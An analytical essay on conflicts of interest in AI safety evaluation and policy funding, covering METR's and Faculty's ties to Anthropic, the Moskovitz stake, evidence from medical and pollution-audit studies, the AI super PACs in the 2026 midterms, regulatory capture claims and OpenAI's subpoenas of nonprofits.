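| METR | Foundations and other donors | Its findings, subject to narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Donors, including SFF's | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Faculty | Anthropic, through Accenture | Less than METR, under a partnership at an early stage |

METR has by far the best access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what the company removed.

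These terms came after some bargaining. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers published, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had later become more open.

Gyges argued in September that METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff and held no power that the company couldn't take back. The October terms partly address the complaint about power, since METR can now publish bad news without permission. But Anthropic chose METR and may decide not to invite it again. Protos reports that the agreement announced in September was for eight weeks. An evaluator whose influence depends on access may fear losing that access as much as a charity fears losing a grant.

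Faculty has the simplest conflict, because Anthropic pays it to evaluate Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Less than a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is so large that its survival can hardly depend on Anthropic's fee. But since December 2025 it has also partnered with Anthropic to sell services based on Claude, and it may not want to annoy an important partner.

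### The accusation against METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and named METR as a suitable evaluator. Two days later Kevin Bass, a Substack writer who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), attacked the idea. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic stock had grown to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. He said Good Ventures was the main funder of a network that includes METR, so METR could not risk threatening Anthropic's growth. He called for a congressional investigation. Protos, which reported the claims without checking them, counted nearly 5 million views.

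Good Ventures' tax returns don't show how large the stake is. The foundation had $7.94 billion of assets in June 2024, before the couple moved their shares. A later return shows $10.1 billion, but according to Protos, that return groups private investments into general categories and doesn't list Anthropic. The increase of about $2.2 billion isn't evidence of a large transfer either, because assets had grown by almost as much the year before.

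Bass's $7.7 billion matches a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May. Bass treated that upper limit as the actual holding. Forbes had also put the stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025, which would be about 0.27% of Anthropic at the $183 billion valuation from its most recent funding round at the time. The two estimates are consistent if the $500 million was the stake's value in early 2025, when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion, because the stake would then have been about 0.8%. The true figure could therefore be close to Bass's.

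The table uses both estimates. It assumes that Good Ventures holds the stake, has about $10 billion of other assets and has sold none of the shares.

| Price used | Stake, lower estimate | Share of assets | Stake, upper estimate | Share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, May 2026 | $2.6 billion | 21% | $7.7 billion | 44% |
| Offer price, November 2026 | $3.7 billion | 27% | $10.8 billion | 52% |
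| 30 November 2026 | $4.7 billion | 32% | $13.9 billion | 58% |

Bass's September claim that Anthropic made up most of the portfolio was therefore probably wrong, although it may be true now. He seems to have compared the new value of the stake with the old value of the whole foundation.

He was also wrong that the network would collapse without Anthropic. Good Ventures would still have about $10 billion, and late in 2025 Moskovitz had another $11 billion of his own. But a crash would probably slow the giving. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures would provide $4.5 billion for global health from 2026 through 2028. That is more than half of the $8 billion that, according to KSL, Coefficient had directed to all causes since 2014. Reid expects much more money from Good Ventures in the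 coming years. Rising AI shares are a likely reason for that confidence, but much of the extra money is going to fight malaria, so it does little for AI evaluators.

The evidence for the next link, from Good Ventures to METR, is weaker. Infobae says that METR's funders include organisations related to effective altruism, and Open Philanthropy supported the Alignment Research Center while METR was still part of it. Protos reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Bass also accused, received $3.7 million in two awards, but it gives no figure for any grant from Coefficient or Good Ventures to METR. To show that METR depends on Moskovitz, Bass would need to show that a large part of its $71 million came from him.

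Even if METR were funded by Good Ventures, it would gain very little by writing a mild report. Suppose a critical report lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%. On the upper estimate of its holding, Good Ventures would lose $540 million at the offer price. If it paid out a tenth of its money each year and 40% of that went to AI, roughly Coefficient's recent proportion, its AI grantees would together lose about $22 million a year. If METR normally received a twentieth of the AI money, it would lose $1.1 million a year. It could lose far more in donations if people stopped believing its reports.

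Good Ventures has much more at stake, so the realistic danger would be pressure from the funder. No public evidence shows that Moskovitz or Tuna has tried to influence a verdict on Anthropic. Such pressure might leave no evidence, but Moskovitz's call for Anthropic to slow down is hard to reconcile with an effort to keep its share price high.

### Whether the verdicts look biased

Bass considers METR's reviews of Anthropic suspiciously positive. In October 2025 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low, but criticised some of Anthropic's reasoning. A favourable conclusion suggests bias only if the real risk was higher, and nobody outside the company has had enough information to establish that. METR's wider access in 2026 should make its later reports more informative and easier to compare with what goes wrong afterwards.

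Other groups with money from this circle have criticised Anthropic or examined it closely. MIRI wants the whole industry, including Anthropic, to stop. Transformer, which Tarbell publishes, mapped Anthropic's connections to effective altruism and disclosed that its own main funder was Coefficient. Tarbell says donors have no control over its reporting.

Bass replies that warnings about AI help Anthropic too, because they make its models sound powerful and encourage rules that would favour it. Some warnings may well have that effect. But if he treats praise for Anthropic as proof that METR is compromised and alarm about AI as proof that Tarbell is, it's hard to think of any report that would count against his theory. A better test would compare what different evaluators, such as METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, conclude about the same model. If groups with ties to Anthropic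 were consistently gentler than groups without them, that would be evidence of bias.

Fear of losing a grant is harder to test because it affects what people decide not to write. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation lost Good Ventures' support in 2024, has argued that Moskovitz's worries about his reputation increasingly limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy disputed his account. Good Ventures described the areas it stopped funding as less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, but its grants could be most of the income of groups working in those areas.

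The known cases of lost funding don't seem to involve criticism of Anthropic. But MIRI, one of the industry's harshest critics, was among the groups that lost support, and Moskovitz did not fully explain the decisions. A cautious charity director might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to embarrass a large donor. The risk is greater at Redwood, which gets tens of millions of dollars a year from one funder, than at METR, which has several.

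### What sponsorship does in other fields

Medicine has the best evidence on how funding affects results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that had compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27% more often than other studies did (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%). At that rate, if half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of industry-sponsored ones would. Industry-sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 34% more often.

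The usual measures of study quality did not explain the gap. The sponsored studies were about as good at assigning patients to treatments, for example, and somewhat better at blinding. Companies can get better results in ways these measures miss, such as testing a new drug against too low a dose of an old one. They may also choose to test more promising drugs. The review compared existing studies, whose sponsors were not randomly assigned, so it can't show how much of the difference is bias.

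Drug-company sponsorship most closely resembles an AI laboratory hiring its own evaluator. A drug company often chooses the comparison, owns the data and helps write the paper. A foundation that gives METR a general grant and also owns Anthropic shares does none of these things, so the 27% figure can't serve as an estimate of bias at METR. In both fields, though, a sponsor can influence a result through the choice of question, without anybody falsifying an answer.

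An experiment in India is a better guide to how evaluators should be paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%.

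The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a different system, which assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

Several changes happened together, so the experiment can't show how much the central pool contributed by itself. Pollution is also easier to measure than the chance that an AI system will deceive its owners, and nobody can easily repeat a METR assessment with a second instrument. But the old Gujarat system had the same basic weakness as Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, which is that the company chooses and pays the evaluator.

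### Which safeguards help

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, and METR and Transformer both practise it. It helps readers decide whom to believe, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had volunteers estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see it better. When the advisers earned more if the volunteers guessed high, they recommended about $20 on average if the conflict was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it. The volunteers discounted the disclosed advice, but not by enough. Perhaps the advisers felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning. The effect may be smaller for professional evaluators, who have reputations to protect.

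Recusal means that a person with a conflict stays out of the decision. Karnofsky could leave the room whenever Coefficient Giving's board discusses a group that evaluates Anthropic. Recusal is much harder for Moskovitz and Tuna, because the money comes from them. They could let other people choose, as Moskovitz partly did in SFF's 2026 round, though even there the donors have the last word. Coefficient also tells its staff to disclose gifts worth more than $50 and to get approval before accepting outside pay. Those rules make sense, but the largest conflicts involve its donors and the owners of billions of dollars in shares.

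Coefficient adopted a more serious safeguard on 22 October 2026. It sometimes invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity, and by default it will now give the equity it receives directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Coefficient wants to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Manifund reports that these investments could total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

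This removes most of the financial interest, since a charity that buys mosquito nets has no say in AI grants. Good Ventures could still get a small indirect benefit if the shares made the malaria charity rich, because it could then give less to malaria and more to something else. But the charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion over six years, so it is unlikely to run out of uses for the money soon.

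The new rule covers future investments, so it doesn't apply to the Anthropic stake. If Good Ventures holds that stake, it could address the conflict of interest without reducing its planned giving. Once the restrictions on selling end, it could use Anthropic shares to pay part of the $4.5 billion it has promised for global health and keep its other assets for AI grants. AI safety groups would then have little reason to care about Anthropic's share price. But Good Ventures would give up the chance of larger AI budgets if the price kept rising, which may be why it hasn't done this.

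Funders that refuse company money, such as the Astralis Foundation, offer another way to avoid this conflict of interest. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years through his own foundation, whose grantees include the evaluator Apollo Research. Neither foundation is yet large enough to replace Coefficient. As more of the field's potential donors earn their money at Anthropic, refusing that money will also mean giving up more funding.

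Taxpayers could fund this work instead. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models at public expense, so it doesn't need a grant from anyone who holds shares in Anthropic. But its Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million, combines public money with private money from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences. Governments also have their own interests. Britain wants AI companies to invest there, and it signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in February 2025.

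A compulsory levy would spare taxpayers the cost and take the choice of evaluator away from the companies. Amodei compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The main US supervisor of national banks gets nearly all its money from fees the banks must pay, and a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes a report. AI companies could pay similar fees, with a public body assigning the evaluators. Companies could set up a voluntary version sooner, but any of them could leave after a bad review.

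## Donor money in AI policy

Such a levy would need a law, and both donors who worry about AI and investors who want lighter rules have spent heavily to influence lawmakers. In the November 2026 American midterm elections, the main political networks on the two sides together spent about $117 million, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. That is nearly twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its largest grant round.

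### What American law lets donors pay for

American charities may do a little lobbying. Most charities that lobby regularly can choose a limit based on their annual spending. They may use 20% of the first $500,000 for lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A charity that spends $2 million a year can spend $250,000 of it on lobbying. Under this limit, FLI could have spent at most $1 million on lobbying in 2025, about 2% of its budget.

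The limit applies only to lobbying, which the tax rules define narrowly as asking legislators to act on particular legislation or asking the public to press them to do so. An advertisement that warns about superintelligence without mentioning a bill usually doesn't count. FLI could therefore spend far more than $1 million on marketing and communications without breaking the limit, and its lobbying costs alone would be a poor measure of its political work.

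An advocacy nonprofit, called a 501(c)(4) after a section of the tax code, can lobby without limit. Donors use political action committees (PACs) to influence elections. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums, which the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) traces to the Supreme Court's 2010 Citizens United decision.

| Channel | Lobbying | Elections | Public list of donors | Tax deduction |
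|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Limited | None | Usually no | Yes |
| Advocacy nonprofit | Unlimited | Allowed if it isn't the main activity | Usually no | No |
| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited, but without coordinating with candidates | Yes | No |
| Ordinary PAC | Not its purpose | Small gifts straight to candidates | Yes, above $200 | No |

Anthropic formed an ordinary PAC, AnthroPAC, in April 2026. Its employees can each give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). They can also give directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) reports that they had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March, compared with 162 worth more than $300,000 from OpenAI's staff. A dollar given to a campaign is worth more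 than a dollar spent by a super PAC, because the campaign can spend it on staff or on whatever message it thinks works best.

US law bars foreigners who aren't permanent residents from spending money on American elections, so the AI safety donor Jaan Tallinn can fund research and advocacy in the United States but not a super PAC.

### Fellows in Congress

Donors can also pay people who work inside government. The Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022 with nearly $3 million. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such fellows' salaries.

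Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three other senators for AI legislation, and each of those senators had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to make companies obtain a licence before working on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight told Politico that fellows shouldn't work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, didn't direct fellows to particular offices and didn't select them for their views on AI risk. However, in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, although it also said it expected no particular worldview.

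Horizon copied an established practice. TechCongress, a similar programme, has placed 140 technologists in congressional offices, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Zwetsloot argued that offices without their own experts are at the mercy of corporate lobbyists. This is a fair defence of fellowships in general but a weaker defence of having one dominant funder, especially when Dustin Moskovitz still owned Anthropic shares.

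Horizon's funding has since come from more sources, at least on paper. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million. Another $14.0 million came from two organisations that sponsor donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show who recommended those grants. According to fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it takes no corporate money, but this would still allow gifts from a donor whose fortune consists of one company's shares.

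Congress never passed a licensing law, so Politico's headline that the network had taken over Washington was too strong. A later Politico article, excerpted in *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a counter-campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. In the same article, Congressman Ted Lieu, who had once said that advanced AI "freaked" him out, said he wanted to know the specific threat before he would legislate. Horizon has kept going and had more than 100 fellows and alumni by July 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

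### FLI and the EU AI Act

FLI had more success in Brussels. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. A program that sorted job applications would have faced strict rules, but a general model that could sort applications, write computer code and answer medical questions would largely have been exempt. That year, FLI argued that the law should also cover general-purpose systems, because otherwise small firms that build products on a model would have duties that only the model's developer could fulfil.

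Member states' governments began to add such systems to the text before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A year later, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting the developers of these models regulate themselves. FLI campaigned against the proposal, and the final Act kept binding rules. Developers must document their models. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

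ChatGPT's popularity probably did more than FLI to persuade politicians that general models mattered. But FLI had pointed out the gap early, when few others outside the industry were working on it, which is when a small organisation has the best chance of changing a draft. The rules FLI wanted apply to Anthropic, in which FLI's co-founder Tallinn owned shares.

FLI's demands went much further in October 2025, when it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Vitalik Buterin, whose gift allowed FLI to afford this sort of campaign, has rejected its turn to politics.

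### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, the first large AI super PAC, started in August 2025. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to reward friendly candidates in both parties and punish hostile ones. Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI that doesn't "unduly constrain" development. Two former congressmen set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants stricter rules and defends states' right to make their own.

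| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known backers | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million to the affiliated nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

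The backers' figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), Anthropic (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The spending and results come from NDTV Profit. Leading the Future claimed much larger resources, including $125 million raised in 2025. Its main committee had reported receipts of $75.98 million by 14 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). If Reuters' figures are right, the venture firm, its two founders and the Brockmans supplied nearly all of those receipts.

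Leading the Future's higher success rate is not very impressive, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The winners Leading the Future backed also did not always side with its funders. The group spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders oppose.

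Most of Leading the Future's advertisements weren't about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that promoted a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". This may be an effective tactic, but a candidate who wins on such a message has no obligation to voters on AI policy.

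The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent about $8 million to defeat him, but he lost.

Leading the Future lost some support because of the victory. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, abandoned plans to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he wouldn't give again.

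In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws, won House seats with Public First's help. But two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, so candidates who promised to regulate it had an advantage that did not come from donors. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes hostility to the industry as part of a much wider Democratic victory.

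Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so new AI rules would still need at least four Republican votes and probably Trump's signature. Blocking a law usually costs less than passing one, which favours Leading the Future. But the national law it wants, which would override state AI laws, faces the same obstacle, and a deadlock would leave the states free to regulate.

### Who hides what

Public First is the less open of the two about its donors. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) that passes money to super PACs. The super PACs have to name the nonprofit as the source, but the nonprofit doesn't have to name its own donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors had reached super PACs this way. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million,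 and Anthropic had given $20 million of that by then, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The super PAC Leading the Future names its donors, but its spending is harder to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the PAC sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this breaks disclosure rules. The PAC also supports Build American AI, an advocacy nonprofit that can keep the names of its other donors private.

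Anthropic gave Public First Action $40 million on the condition that it not be used to influence elections. CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first $20 million as money for candidates, which contradicts Anthropic's terms. Even with the restriction, the gift can help the group spend other money on elections. If a nonprofit had planned to spend $10 million of its own on public education, a $10 million gift for education frees that money for other uses. The gift also funds more non-electoral work, which a 501(c)(4) needs plenty of if it wants to spend heavily on elections.

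### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend rules to their advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging startups. Applied to donors, the accusation is that shareholders in AI companies fund campaigns for rules that would protect those companies from competition.

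Donor money in AI policy can be a problem even if the donors are sincere. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this point in 2023 using the example of Prohibition, when Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they thought it wicked and bootleggers got rich from the ban. On this view, the problem arises when a rule helps a company the donors have invested in. To show that the donors are themselves bootleggers, a critic would also need evidence that they support rules that help the company more readily than rules that hurt it.

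A rule that costs a large company money can still help it by burdening smaller competitors more. Suppose that audits and paperwork cost any AI developer $5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $600 million would spend 0.8%. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, but then the burden relative to revenue is heaviest for a company that has just grown past the limit.

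Licensing, which Blumenthal favoured in 2023, fits the accusation best. A company without a licence would be shut out, and the existing leaders could most easily afford to apply. Jeff Alstott of RAND, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff and asked them to keep it off the public internet. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted licences. But Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company in which Moskovitz had invested, opposed them because they looked "like picking winners".

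California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. FLI and the Center for AI Safety's political arm supported it, and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for major changes, including removing the state's power to act before a disaster, and gave only qualified support after Wiener accepted many of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Safety groups wanted a stronger law than Anthropic did, which suggests they were not working for its shareholders.

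The next California law, SB 53, fits Sacks's argument better because Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so the law required little extra work from it and forced competitors to do something similar. However, the main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Startups below that line have almost no obligations under the law, so it doesn't protect Anthropic from the firms Sacks was worried about.

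New York's RAISE Act caused another disagreement. When the legislature passed it in June 2025, Clark criticised its broad wording and warned that its fines could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to California's law that December, and Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it. Public First, which several Anthropic employees had supported, later spent more on supporting the bill's author than on any other cause.

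The June 2026 draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a useful test because it offered safety advocates part of what they wanted. The largest developers would have to undergo audits twice a year and could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, which safety advocates criticised, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A company that wanted to secure its lead cheaply might well have preferred one predictable set of rules.

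The accusation of regulatory capture is weak for these bills. Most of them place the heaviest duties on companies such as Anthropic, and the donors' grantees have often asked for more than Anthropic would accept. The accusation is more convincing against parts of Anthropic's agenda. The company wants tighter export controls on AI chips and action against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. There are security arguments for both, but both would also hold back Chinese competitors, and limits on distillation would make Anthropic's products harder to copy.

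Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. Something like this happened in June 2026, when the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced the company to withdraw public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models until the end of the month.

### The same charge against the investors

Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in OpenAI and in many AI startups, and Brockman has a large stake in OpenAI. Rules that delayed a new model could cost both money. Their financial interest in policy is therefore more direct than that of safety donors, since the argument that those donors would profit from regulation relies on a complicated account of its effects on competitors.

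The investors also have a public argument for a single national standard. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that a patchwork of state laws favours companies with "deep-pocketed" legal departments, as Lima-Strong (2026) reports in *Transcript*. This would explain why a firm with many startups to protect wants one standard. It is a less natural motive for Brockman, whose company, OpenAI, is one of the large companies that the patchwork supposedly helps. He says that supporting AI doesn't mean opposing regulation, and OpenAI has called for federal safety rules. But his money helped defeat the politician who wrote a safety law that OpenAI had welcomed.

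Each side exaggerates the other's resources. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, claimed that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and had another $37.8 billion in pledges, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Most of the spending probably wasn't on AI, since global health has received the largest share of Moskovitz and Tuna's money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from the AI industry for the midterms, but this total includes Anthropic's gifts to a group that wants stricter rules.

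### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI suspected that its critics were working for a competitor. In August 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, it subpoenaed several small nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring. One was Encode, which had supported Musk in court and was campaigning for SB 53. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, received a second subpoena addressed to him personally, according to *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025).

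OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was backing the groups. That was a reasonable question in a lawsuit where Musk's motives mattered, but Calvin says OpenAI also demanded all his private communications about SB 53, which the California legislature was then considering. thezvi's *OpenAI #15* reproduces Calvin's statement that Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to its staff.

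The Midas Project got a similar demand. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that the group's founder and only employee, Tyler Johnston, learned of it when his roommate texted him that a man was at the door with legal papers. OpenAI asked for the group's communications with journalists and lawmakers, among others, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Johnston said that the group had never spoken to Musk or taken his money and would have told OpenAI so if asked. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* quotes him as saying that insurers had refused to cover the Midas Project because of news about the subpoena.

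Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a normal way to preserve evidence and look for conflicts of interest. He said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to make it fit with other standards. But Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

No public evidence shows that Musk or Zuckerberg secretly funded Encode or the Midas Project. OpenAI had a better reason to question Encode than the Midas Project, because Encode had taken a side in the case. A narrow request to either group about Musk's money would have answered OpenAI's question. OpenAI's demands for messages to legislators and reporters went well beyond funding. A group with one employee can hardly afford the lawyers to resist such demands. American courts have recognised since the 1950s that forcing a group to disclose its supporters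 can frighten them away, even when the group has nothing improper to hide.

### Paying for journalism

Donors also fund reporting on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, pays for journalists to work in established newsrooms. Bankman-Fried, who funded journalism more widely, invested about $10 million in Semafor. His family's foundation gave Vox a grant for a reporting project, which Vox suspended when FTX collapsed.

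Newsrooms usually guard against donor influence by barring donors from choosing stories, or from seeing or changing them before publication. The Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association, also requires its members to name anyone who gives $5,000 or more. When a newsroom hosts a journalist paid by someone else, its own editors should decide what the journalist covers, and it should tell readers who pays.

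There is some evidence that Transformer's rules work. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, cares about AI safety, but Transformer criticized Public First Action, the leading political group on the AI safety side, for hiding its donors and judged Leading the Future more open. An editor protecting the funder's cause would have had reason to leave that story to someone else.

Such rules can't make the choice of subject neutral. A donor who pays for ten reporters to cover AI and none to cover local hospitals changes what the public reads about, even if every article is fair. Newsrooms accept the money because few can afford AI specialists, much as congressional offices accept Horizon's fellows.
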